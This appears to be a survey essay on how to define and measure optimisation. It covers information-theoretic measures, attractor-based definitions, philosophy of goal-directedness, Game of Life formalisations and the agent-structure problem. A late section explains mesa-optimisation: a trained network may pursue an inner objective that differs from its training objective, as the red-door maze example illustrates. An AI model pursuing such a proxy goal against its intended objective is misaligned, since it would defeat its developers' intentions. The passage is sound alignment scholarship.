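For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the powers of two are 1, 8 and 16, so Z is 25 and the code lengths are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The default averages 2.31 bits. The sure 3 saves 0.67 bits and the gamble adds 0.33, so this time the ranking is right. But multiplying the utilities by ten, which doesn't change the preferences, increases the saving from the sure 3 to 6.7 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that these bits are relabelled units of utility, so the proposal fails as a measure of amount.

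Wentworth points out in the original post that the scale is arbitrary, since each utility function yields a whole family of distributions, one for every positive multiplier. This matters more than he allowed in the comments. A reader imagined a person who likes three quarters of all possible states equally and dislikes the rest equally. Giving her what she wants shrinks the set of possible states by only 0.42 bits, which the reader thought was a poor guide to how much the change matters. Wentworth replied that compression gives a meaningful sense of large and small changes, while utility does not. Under his formula, however, if all states are equally likely at first, the saving is a quarter of the multiplier, which can be any positive number. The 0.42 figure comes from counting states, as Yudkowsky does.

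Ortega and Braun, in *A conversion between utility and information*, derive the same conversion from axioms. They require rewards to be real numbers, to be higher for more probable events, and to add up, so that the reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus that of the croissant given the coffee. Only k log P, where P is the event's probability, meets these requirements, and the constant k is free here too. Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already made the same points, and MacDermott confirmed in the comments that one term of Friston's "expected free energy" is the same quantity.

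Wentworth wanted an interpretation from the equivalence more than a measure. The average code length splits into two parts, the unpredictability (entropy) of the actual outcomes and the mismatch between their distribution and M. He takes this to mean that a utility maximiser tries to make the world look like a particular model. This interpretation holds when something keeps the entropy fixed, as thermodynamics may, or when extra variables are added to the description until the total entropy no longer depends on the choice. Without such a condition, maximising utility can lead away from M. In the example, a world that matched M exactly would still produce the worst outcome one time in 25 and would have an expected utility of 3.52, while an unconstrained maximiser would choose the outcome with utility 4 every time. A commenter made this point, and Wentworth accepted that the two terms are not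 in balance.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping linearity, in a proposal reported in the 2023 sequel. He first measures disturbance, which is how far a distribution departs from the default, regardless of any goal. The amount of optimisation is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility, so disturbance that did not serve the goal does not add to it.

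The sequel measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence from p to p′ is the sum of p(x) log₂(p(x)/p′(x)) over all outcomes, which is the average number of bits wasted by encoding outcomes from p with a code designed for p′. The smallest change to the default that matches the expected utility of a certain 3 is to move half of the worst outcome's probability to the best, which makes the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The expected utility is then exactly 3, and the divergence is 0.14 bits. Making the 3 certain reduces the probability of the other two outcomes to zero, which is a far larger change than that expected utility requires.

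When expected utility falls below the default's level, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to that level. All three proposals that measure optimisation in bits can now be compared on the same example.

| Result | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's bits | Wentworth's bits saved | Garrabrant's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default left alone | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
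| The 3 for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Even chance of 0 and 4 | 2 | 0.79 | −0.33 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure orders the results correctly and, unlike Wentworth's, would give the same figures if every utility were ten times larger. But a single outcome no longer has a score. We can measure how much optimisation a car factory performs, given the range of cars it tends to produce, but not how much went into a particular car.

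A simple bet shows a second drawback. Suppose a process must choose between a right option and a wrong one, and the default is a fair coin flip.

| Chance of choosing right | Yudkowsky | Garrabrant | Garrabrant with the divergence reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 1 |

Yudkowsky's average is the chance of being right times one bit, so it can't exceed one bit, and it gives the coin itself half a bit. Garrabrant's score correctly starts at zero but has no ceiling, because the divergence averages over what the *default* would produce, and the default produces the wrong option half the time. As the process gets more reliable, a code designed for its results gives the wrong option an ever longer description. Once the process is infallible, the code has no description for the wrong option, and the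 waste is infinite.

This problem affects more than edge cases. If the default sometimes fails, any process that is certain to get the best outcome scores infinity, whether it picks the right option out of two or out of a million. Yudkowsky's measure gives the first 1 bit and the second about 20 bits, and the purpose of counting bits was to tell such cases apart.

As the last column shows, reversing the divergence so that it averages over what the process produces might repair the measure. Certainty then scores 1 bit for the coin and 20 bits for the million options, in agreement with Yudkowsky, and the default still scores zero. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that other notions of disturbance are possible, and for positive scores this one looks better than the one they chose. Like every measure so far, it still needs a default distribution, which is hard to specify because it requires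 imagining the world without the optimiser.

### Optimising power as a dial

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, turn the problem round. They don't ask how much power a given result reveals. They take a number k for the power as given, and state what must happen as it grows. An optimiser, on their definition, takes a power k, a target value function and an initial distribution over states, and returns a new distribution with four properties:

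1. At k = 0, the distribution stays as it was.
2. The expected value of the target never falls as k rises.
3. As k goes to infinity, the probability of exceeding any level below the highest attainable value goes to 1.
4. As k goes to infinity, the expected value approaches the highest attainable value.

The third and fourth properties sound alike but are not equivalent when values are unbounded. Suppose an optimiser reaches a state worth k² with probability 1/k and a worthless state otherwise. As k increases, its expected value, k, grows without limit, but the probability of ending up with nothing approaches 1. Property 3 excludes this optimiser. Now suppose the best state is worth 1, and an optimiser reaches it with probability 1 − 1/k but otherwise lands in a state worth −k. Its probability of success approaches 1, but its expected value is −1/k, which approaches 0 rather than 1. Property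 4 excludes this optimiser. The two properties are equivalent for bounded values, and the paper's results concern only those.

The paper's main example, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(k × value) and rescales the total to 1. With values of 0, 3 and 4 and equal initial probabilities, the best state has a probability of 33% at k = 0, 72% at k = 1 and more than 99.99% at k = 10. By a standard result, exactly this kind of reweighting reaches a given expected utility with the least disturbance, as measured by the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure.

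A definition this general allows proofs about all optimisers at once. Cross and colleagues imagine a railway junction with four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The junction's controller assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the collision at 1. With enough optimisation power, the controller will cause the collision, whatever kind of optimiser it is.

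However, the axioms do not supply a measure, because they do not require k to mean the same thing for two different optimisers. An optimiser that jumps straight to the best state at any k above zero satisfies all four properties, and so does one that behaves at k as the Boltzmann optimiser does at k². Comparing values of k can show that an optimiser has become more powerful, but not by how much. MacDermott has since worked on a different quantity, goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines it by how well something's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function.

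### Whether optimisation needs utilities at all

All the repairs so far add utilities to Yudkowsky's ranking. Altair thinks utilities belong to a different subject, and writes in his *Draft* that the criterion of optimisation is "emphatically not a utility function". In his view, only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between uncertain prospects.

Altair's example in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* has five states, ranked from A at the bottom to E at the top. An agent in state C can choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which option is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both options have an expected utility of 2.4. If E is worth 5 instead, the second is better, and if A is worth −1 and E is still worth 4, the first is better. He says gradient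 descent never faces this kind of choice because it just follows the slope down.

One commenter replied that weights could be found for mindless processes too. If a ball rolling down a hill ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, those frequencies might serve as something like utilities. The commenter acknowledged a problem with this, since a utility function inferred from what a system usually does will make the system look good at doing it. Altair answered that he had never needed the weights, and that he works only with deterministic systems, where frequencies do not arise.

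*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) challenges that restriction. Most systems of interest are uncertain in practice, so comparing two optimisers usually means comparing gambles. An ordering of states is sometimes enough to do this. For example, an even chance of the best and third-best states beats an even chance of the second-best and fourth-best, whatever the states are worth. But if the second optimiser reaches the second-best state nine times in ten, the answer depends on how much better the best state is. Using bits turns the ordering into numbers, but the bits then serve as utilities, and the essay concludes that the problem has become one of maximising reward.

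This objection works against using an ordering to compare how strongly things optimise, but not against Altair's definition. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* acknowledges that an ordering shows whether a trajectory is going up, but usually not which of two trajectories is optimising more strongly. For that, it says, one would bring in a probability measure "or even a utility function".

An ordering of states doesn't settle when to compare two systems, even if both are deterministic. Suppose one machine brings the tray of coins to three heads within a few seconds and then lets it fall back to three tails, while another holds it at two heads indefinitely. The first machine ranks higher if they are compared early, but the second ranks higher later on. Averaging over time would again require assigning numbers to the states. In a comment on the 2024 essay, Altair said that he never combines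 the states along a trajectory, because later states supersede earlier ones. However, a system that runs forever has no last state to judge.

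## Reaching a target despite disturbance

A system that runs forever has no last state, but there may be a state it keeps returning to. Alex Flint uses this idea to define optimisation in *The ground of optimization* (2020). An optimising system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint needs no default distribution because he compares where a system ends up with where it could have started, whereas Yudkowsky compares an outcome with what would have happened without the optimiser.

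The definition requires the system to contain both whatever does the optimising and whatever undergoes it, so nobody needs to divide the world into agent and surroundings first. The basin has to be broad, which excludes a clockwork device that turns each coin over once, since it reaches three heads only from three tails. The target set has to be small compared with the basin, which excludes a rock lying unchanged on a beach. The system also has to recover from disturbances, which excludes billiard balls bouncing around a table, because moving one of them a few inches will probably make the balls come to rest in different places.

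Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 shows how the clauses work together. It replaces an estimate x with the average of x and 2/x. When x is too large, 2/x is too small, and the average lies between them. From 1, the estimates are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. If someone overwrites the 1.4167 with a 3 while the program is running, the next estimates are 1.8333, 1.4621, 1.4150 and 1.4142. The disturbance adds three steps but doesn't change the answer. Few programs would recover from such a change. Overwriting a variable in a running web server, for example, would usually cause a wrong answer or a crash.

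The basin for √2 is all positive numbers. From −1, the estimates are −1.5, −1.4167 and −1.4142, which lead to the negative root, and at 0 the method fails because it would have to divide by zero. Flint's own program uses gradient descent, and he writes that its first estimate can be any number. This is wrong, but it doesn't affect his point. With his step size, an estimate that starts at 0 stays there, one that starts at −1 leads to the negative root, and one that starts at 30 goes to about −78, then 1,800, and then to numbers too large for the computer.

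A program that minimises a function algebraically in a single pass has no running estimate to disturb. It solves an optimisation problem without moving towards a target over time. Whether this counts against Flint's definition depends on which of the two senses of "optimisation" the definition is meant to capture.

### From a ball in a valley to a house

A ball in a valley passes Flint's test. It rolls to the bottom from wherever in the valley it starts, even if someone pushes it on the way. It needs some friction, or it would roll back and forth forever. It tolerates changes to its position and speed but little else, since a ball reshaped into a cube would stay on the slope.

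A satellite fails the test because a nudge moves it into a slightly different orbit, where it stays. An orbit under gravity alone doesn't draw in nearby paths, so it isn't a true limit cycle (a loop that a system settles into and repeats), though Flint later uses a satellite as an example of one. Whether a satellite passes also depends on the target and on what belongs to the system. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere will bring a low satellite down from many different orbits, so it resembles the ball if the target is wreckage on the ground. If the system includes thrusters that correct the satellite's course, it passes with its orbit as the target.

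*The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from the Brussels research centre CLEA, lists thermostats among systems that correct themselves to reach a goal. Suppose somebody sets a thermostat to 20°C, and the heater can keep the room up to 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. If an open window cools the room to 14°C, the heater brings it back to 20°C after someone shuts the window. But if it is −10°C outside, the room can't get above 15°C. An unheated room also returns to one temperature, that of the outside air, so recovering from a disturbance doesn't distinguish it from the heated room. But if the outdoor temperature falls from 10°C to 0°C, the unheated room cools with it, while the heated one stays at 20°C.

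Flint's tree grows in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. Its target set contains a huge number of configurations, because a full-grown tree can have many shapes, but these are still a tiny share of all the ways to arrange the same atoms. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, but the tree still grows to full size. It may even sprout again after someone cuts it down at the base.

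Flint imagines a house being built in a closed chamber that holds builders, materials, a blueprint, food and a power source. If a visitor takes down some walls overnight, the builders put up new ones. If the visitor scrambles the contents so thoroughly that no builders remain, no house will be built. Even without a visitor, the food and power eventually run out, and after long enough only a uniform gas is left. Flint therefore suggests either assuming an outside power supply or judging the system only up to a stated time.

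### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of biology had worked out much of this by the 1960s. They wanted to say what a hunting falcon has in common with a heat-seeking missile, without appealing to minds, designers or evolutionary history. Matthew Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) sets out their account, which Ernest Nagel named the system-property theory.

The theory rests on two properties, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon hunting prey is plastic because it heads for the prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes its flight when the prey moves.

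Plasticity corresponds to Flint's broad basin. Persistence corresponds roughly to his robustness, but it also requires something in the system to compensate for the disturbance. Nagel excluded balls and pendulums from goal-directed systems by requiring that the disturbance and the compensation be independent, so that either could happen without the other. A person can get cold without shivering, or shiver without getting cold, but pushing a ball up the side of a valley necessarily puts it on a slope where gravity pulls it back down.

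In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff described goal-directed behaviour in terms of what would have happened in other circumstances. He held that a response suits its circumstances if different ones, within some range, would have produced a different response that still led to the same outcome. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby was more concerned with survival. As *Multi-Agent Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (2016) explains, he took homeostasis to be a reaction that keeps certain "essential variables" within limits beyond which the system fails. His target is therefore a multidimensional region rather than a single point. Ashby also described "ultrastable" systems, which respond to an essential variable leaving its range by changing how they behave until the variable returns.

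According to the system-property theory, a system is goal-directed because of its internal organisation. The biologist Daniel McShea argued from 2012 onwards that the direction comes instead from a larger field around the system. For example, a bacterium swimming towards food may stray, but it remains inside the food's chemical gradient, which keeps guiding it.

Francis Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) derives plasticity and persistence from dynamical systems theory by treating goals as attractors. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) defines an attractor as a region that a system can enter but not leave. Plasticity follows because many states, together called the attractor's basin, lead into the same region. Persistence follows because the system still arrives after a disturbance that leaves it inside the basin. Strictly, a system exposed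 to random shocks has no attractors, since a shock can always push it out. Such a system can only be said to be more likely to enter a region than to leave it, and Flint's word "tendency" allows for this.

Heylighen also requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium, meaning the system needs a continuing supply of energy to stay there. A heated room and a tree satisfy this, but a ball at the bottom of a bowl doesn't. According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), he excludes the ball because it doesn't show what we would intuitively call goal-directedness. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen adds that a ball goes wherever someone pushes it and doesn't come back, whereas a thirsty animal will travel far to find water. That is true of a ball on level ground, but a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom.

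Lenia, the simulated world that *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* studies, meets many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness but has no obvious energy variable. Oddly, this means its creature-like patterns fail the energy requirement however they behave. By contrast, Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors, even boring ones, are optimisers, and treats agents as the more interesting kind.

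### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint also counts the ball as an optimising system, but only a weak one. He grades systems along three dimensions, one of which is robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but if the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over.

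But cutting one of the robot's wires or flipping one bit of its memory may disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling. The valley with the robot is thus more robust to barriers but less robust to microscopic damage. We can't rank all systems by robustness unless someone decides how to weigh one kind of disturbance against another.

Duality is the extent to which one can separate the engine of optimisation from its object. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves, but a tree has no separate part that makes the rest grow. DNA doesn't qualify as the engine, because every cell has its own copy, altering a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint suggests that a highly dualistic system may survive disturbances to the object but not to the engine. However, duality isn't a reliable sign of a fragile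 engine, as Flint has accepted, since engineers can build a computer system that keeps working when one of its servers fails.

A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it just as good at reaching targets. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else. No such change makes a ball roll to a different place, and making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require altering the genes in all its cells at once. A thermostat is easy to retarget, although turning its dial is not quite a microscopic change. Retargetability separates systems in which a small part sets the target from systems in which the target depends on the whole arrangement.

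### Gases, metal bars and the word "small"

Flint argues that the disorder the universe moves towards is not a small target, which would mean that the universe is not an optimising system, or at most an extremely weak one. The same reasoning applies to a gas, which seems to optimise for disorder because it spreads through its container from almost any start, and spreads again after a disturbance. If each of 100 molecules can be in the left or right half of a box, there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, and 96.5% of them have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left. A gas that starts entirely on the left and spreads out has therefore moved into a set that contains nearly all the possible arrangements.

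Whether a system qualifies as optimising depends on which states we count. If a metal bar is hot at one end, its temperature evens out, and does so again if someone heats the other end. Uniform temperatures are a tiny share of the possible temperature profiles, so the bar qualifies if we count profiles, but not if we count arrangements of atoms.

Flint can't measure the basin and the target by counting arrangements of atoms, because then no closed system would count as optimising. Under the laws of mechanics, two different microscopic states of a closed system never turn into the same state. A basin of a billion such states therefore leads to a billion different states, so the target can't be smaller than the basin. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, the differences between its possible starting points remain in the motion of molecules in the ground and the air. *The role of the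 observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) concludes that goal-directed behaviour requires something like metabolism, because the entropy of whatever reaches the goal has to decrease.

"Small" must therefore refer to a coarser description, such as the ball's position, and somebody has to choose that description. If it lets the ball qualify, it is hard to see what would exclude the metal bar. It seems better to count both and use robustness and retargetability to distinguish them from a team of builders.

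How strong a system looks also depends on how we describe it. A program that keeps setting a variable to zero has a broader basin if the variable is longer, just as the machine that printed 0 scored more bits when it had room for more digits.

Some goals have no target set. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible will want to go faster whatever speed she reaches. An ordering of states would cover her case, but Flint worries that for anything a system does, someone could find an ordering that the system moves up. He wants the definition to pick out systems that return to their course after a disturbance.

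### Which part is the agent?

Flint's definition applies to whole systems, so it doesn't identify which part does the optimising. He regards this as an advantage because he thinks the question of which part is the optimiser often has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a critical review of *The ground of optimization*, objects that Flint's definition leaves out learning, which she considers essential to agents. An agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Unless the definition requires this ability, it groups infectious bacteria and runaway global warming with planners, although they call for very different responses. *A Matter of Time* (2026) also denies that returning to an attractor is enough, because a system can do this without anticipating anything. Flint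 agrees that agents are only some of the optimising systems, but Kosoy complains that he doesn't explain what sets them apart.

One of Flint's readers proposed a way to bring the parts back. An object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimising system for the task's target. The robot solves the task of getting the ball past the barrier. But accounting software also meets this definition, since a person and the software together reliably produce correct accounts. The reader suggested also requiring the result to hold when the person's behaviour changes. The proposal seems workable, but it requires a comparison with a world that lacks the object, which Flint's definition had avoided.

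### Which disturbances count?

Flint's billiard table doesn't count as an optimising system because moving a ball changes where the balls stop. But without friction, balls on a table with pockets would typically keep bouncing until they dropped in. The table has no target if friction is part of the system, but if friction is a disturbance, the table tends towards having all its balls in the pockets, and friction stops them before they all drop in.

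Kosoy points out that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance only puts the system into a new state. If that state is in the basin, the system will move toward the target from there. We still have to decide which variables a disturbance may change, because that determines which states to check for in the basin.

The older theory has the same difficulty, as Tugby shows with an example from Israel Scheffler. A cat crouches at a mousehole, but no mouse appears. To say that the cat was trying to catch one, a follower of Nagel has to say what it would have done if a mouse had come out. Suppose that its owner would have offered it salmon at that moment, and it would have forgotten the mouse. The cat was still waiting for a mouse, so we want to add "provided that no obstacle arises" to the conditional. A complete list of obstacles would never end. But if an obstacle is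 whatever prevents the catch, the conditional says only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is trivially true. Tugby suggests considering whether goal-directedness is a real disposition that no set of conditionals can replace.

We can avoid the empty claim by stating the range of disturbances in advance. For example, anyone can test the claim that "this room returns to 20°C whenever the outdoor temperature is between −5°C and 20°C". A stated range doesn't establish what the cat was after, but it is enough for comparing systems under the same conditions.

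### A formal version in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar make the range of conditions part of the definition. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that all update together. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours out of eight, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three.

Their definition combines a pattern p, which represents the agent, with a context c, which represents its surroundings. Both are states of the grid. The combined state c(p) is c with p's live cells and a border one cell wide copied into it. A property P is a set of states. The pattern p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the grid that starts at c(p) reaches a state in P at some step. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds.

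A block, which is a two-by-two square of live cells, never changes by itself. Let P contain only the state with this block and no other live cells. If the context adds one live cell far away, that cell has no live neighbours and dies at the first step, so the grid reaches P. If the context instead adds the cell in line with one of the block's rows, with a single empty cell between them, the two dead cells next to the block on that side each have three live neighbours. They come alive, and the block grows into a two-by-three rectangle. One step later it becomes a ring of six cells, which never changes again, so this context lies outside the basin.

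Every finite pattern survives the addition of stray cells that die out by themselves, so recovering from the faraway cell doesn't show that a pattern is an optimising system. Krakovna and Kumar noticed this after first thinking that such recoveries made the empty board an optimising system. They don't count the block as one, or the glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally and, like the satellite, doesn't return to its path after a collision. They do count the eater, which destroys gliders that reach it on the right path and then regains its shape. The eater corresponds to the ball in the valley, and a hypothetical eater that moved around the board looking for patterns to destroy would correspond to the ball with the robot.

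Contexts can also contain disturbances that arrive later. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so one that starts 25 cells away arrives after about 100 steps. Reaching P once is enough for robustness, so the coin machine that shows three heads and then falls back to three tails would count as robust. Krakovna and Kumar also define a stricter condition, which requires the grid to stay in P from some step onwards.

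They leave open how to measure the size of C and P. They consider counting states, counting live cells and using the length of the shortest description, but find none clearly right. Counting contexts isn't enough on its own, because a glider can start at any distance from an eater, which makes even that simple set of contexts infinite.

A pattern is retargetable for a set of properties if, for each property, a small change to the pattern yields one that is robust for that property within the same set of contexts. Rotating a glider gun, which fires gliders endlessly, sends the gliders into a different quarter of the board. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer changes its output. But a context can also change the input, for instance with a well-aimed glider, and the computer then works toward the new target and misses the old one. Krakovna and Kumar suspect it may be hard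 for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable, but they leave open how far the trade-off extends.

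## Whether optimisers must search inside

Yudkowsky's measure and Flint's definition both concern what a system brings about, so neither requires looking inside it. Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), argues that one common definition of this kind is too broad. That definition says a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Filan counts Yudkowsky's definition as a version of it.

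A lid on a bottle of water meets the condition. Suppose an open bottle has a one in a thousand chance of still being full after a month of evaporation and knocks, while a closed bottle is almost certain to be full. The lid then scores about 10 bits, nearly as many as the robot that tidied a room. But the lid is only a rigid object, designed by someone who wanted the water to stay in. Filan admits that this case isn't very compelling on its own. Yudkowsky also requires that calling something an optimiser give a simpler description of it, and "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of the lid than one that calls it an optimiser.

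That answer doesn't work for Filan's liver, because the liver is complicated. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do to raise his bank balance much further. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

One commenter proposed saying only that such things are downstream of an optimiser. Filan replied that the earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. Another suggestion was that health is a better candidate than the bank balance for what the liver optimises, because the liver affects its owner's bank balance only through health. This reasoning needs some limit, because the liver affects health only through particular chemicals. Without a limit, everything would count as an optimiser of its own exact physical effects.

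Filan later noticed that the definition also excludes things it should include. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he adapts cases from the philosophy of moral responsibility in which a person does something of his own accord but would have ended up doing it anyway. Suppose one thermostat holds a room at 20°C while a second stands ready to take over if the first fails. The room would be just as warm without the first thermostat, so by this definition the first one optimises nothing, even though it alone is controlling the temperature.

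### Flint's reply

The capped bottle fails Flint's test because the target, all the water being inside, is no smaller than the set of states from which the bottle reaches it, and a molecule placed outside doesn't come back. He accepts that the liver's owner and the economy together form an optimising system whose target is a high bank balance. But he declines to say whether the liver is the part that does the optimising, because he thinks such questions often have no answer.

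The reply about the bottle depends on the choice of target. If the target is water lying still at the bottom, the capped bottle is an optimising system of the same weak kind as a ball in a valley. When someone shakes the bottle, turns it over and puts it back, the water settles again. The cap is part of what makes the system robust, since an open bottle would have spilled.

A commenter on Filan's essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, equipped with manufacturing arms and dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on in a wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, including hostile ones. We can describe this difference without examining how either cap works internally.

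Flint gives up on the liver too early. One can disturb one thing at a time and see whether the liver compensates. When blood sugar falls between meals, a healthy liver releases glucose, but when a person loses their job, their liver does nothing to restore the income. So the liver regulates blood sugar and doesn't pursue money. Another commenter reached a similar verdict by requiring an optimiser to sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and choose between them based on what it senses, in a way that tends to increase some objective. The liver can't meet this definition for money because it doesn't sense the person's bank balance, and the cap can't meet it for anything because it has no senses.

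Filan's cases therefore show that a simple comparison with a world that lacks the system fails as a definition, but they don't show that a definition must mention internal mechanisms. He wanted one that does for a practical reason. Someone who trains a neural network to earn a high reward may get a network that itself optimises, but for something that has only resembled the reward so far. She would like to discover this from the code before running it. In a later review of the essay, Filan wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet developed a definition that would allow this.

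### Training and what it produces

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that runs an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. They exclude bottle caps because a cap runs no algorithm.

Training a neural network involves two candidate optimisers. One is gradient descent, which qualifies because it searches the possible settings of the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds, for settings that give a low loss. The loss measures the network's error on the training examples.

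The trained network is a different program from the one that trains it. An image classifier puts a photograph through a fixed series of arithmetical operations and produces a label. Hubinger and colleagues hold that such networks generally perform no optimisation, although training has optimised them. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because a classifier scores every possible label and someone then picks the highest, which would count as search under a broad enough definition.

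A network could also learn something much closer to planning, such as predicting the results of several plans and choosing the one that scores best on its own objective. There would then be two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they translate as "below". Training selects for the base objective, and the network uses the mesa-objective to choose between plans.

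These objectives can differ because the loss is part of the training program. Once training ends, the network's outputs depend on its weights and its input, and the network doesn't have to represent the loss. The loss affected the weights only through the network's results on the training examples.

Suppose an agent earns a point for reaching a door in each of 1,000 training mazes, where the doors are red and nothing else is. An agent that heads for doors earns 1,000 points. So does one that heads for red things, and so does one that has memorised 1,000 routes and has no objective. Their scores are the same, so the scores don't show which kind of agent training has produced. But if the next mazes have blue doors and some red objects, the first agent still finds the doors, the second goes to the red objects, and the third probably gets lost. (Hubinger and colleagues compare the first two.)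 A network trained to lower a loss therefore doesn't necessarily pursue low loss when it chooses what to do.

Hubinger and colleagues focused on search because they worried about systems that coherently push the world in an unsafe direction, and they assumed that search gives a system enough structure to do this. They concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or even sufficient for this.

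### Selection and control

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), objects that that definition covers only one of two things people mean by optimisation, which he calls selection. Simulated annealing is a typical example. It repeatedly alters a candidate solution at random and usually keeps the better version. It can try any candidate in the space and measure how good it is, and only the final answer counts.

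The other is control. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and can steer but flies only once. It can't try a path, see where the path ends and go back to try another, so each turn affects both the outcome and the options that remain.

The difference matters for measuring optimisation. Simulated annealing has an explicit space of possibilities and an explicit scoring function, so anyone can compare its answer with a randomly chosen candidate. With a missile, the alternatives are flights that never happened. Someone has to decide what an unguided missile would have done, and perhaps also what the missile's goal is. The baseline problem in Yudkowsky's measure therefore arises mostly when measuring control.

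The structural definition excludes control unless the controller happens to use search. Demski's examples can be arranged by what they contain.

| System | Senses and corrects | Represents its target explicitly | Searches over options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No |
| Plant | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
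| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The missile is the hardest case for the structural definition. It may keep a simple model of its target's position and steer by a formula. Under proportional navigation, a standard guidance rule, it turns in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is changing. It can reach a dodging aircraft this way without comparing any flight paths. A chess program is a controller when viewed from outside, because it has to play each game well and can't take moves back, but internally it performs selection by examining and evaluating many possible moves. Demski notes that putting a search inside a controller is the best way people know to build a powerful one, although he thinks systems become agent-like before that stage.

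Demski tries several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact, but none fully satisfies him. One is that selection gets perfect feedback about each option, but many search algorithms use rough estimates. Another is that in selection, earlier choices don't change how good later ones are. But that is also true for a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds, and she has a control problem because she pays for every pull. He suspects that the distinction may be more between ways of analysing a system than between kinds of system, and says he is somewhat confused about it.

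Even a solver doesn't have to search, since one that works algebraically never tries candidates. The structural definition identifies an important mechanism, but it is too narrow to cover all optimisation.

### The giant lookup table

A different objection to inferring search from behaviour is that a table could do whatever a planner does. The table would give the action the planner would take for each sequence of observations it might receive. For the tray of three coins, eight rows are enough, each listing which coins to turn over. Results alone can't distinguish a machine that consults those rows from one that scores all eight states and picks the best.

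Longer tasks need enormous tables. With one yes-or-no observation per step, a table needs over a billion rows for the thirtieth step alone, and more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe for the three-hundredth. Such a table is still possible in principle, so good behaviour alone does not imply search. Good behaviour combined with some realistic limit might.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth considers systems that steer far-away parts of the world into a small set of states. The hoped-for theorem would show that such a system very probably has an internal model of the world and a search process. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) lays out what a proof would need. A "policy", which may or may not be an agent, receives observations from an environment and returns actions. It runs in every environment in some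 class and gets a score for its performance across all of them. The working hypothesis is that agent structure consists of a world model, a planning module and a representation of values.

The class of environments has to be varied. If it contained only mazes without loops, "keep to the left wall" would always succeed, and nobody would call that rule an agent. To exclude lookup tables, Altair limits the length of a policy's description. A table is about the longest way to describe a given behaviour, so a policy that performs well within the limit must have compressed that behaviour somehow, and the hope is that the compression looks like an agent. The limit can't be too tight, because a ten-line program can't do much.

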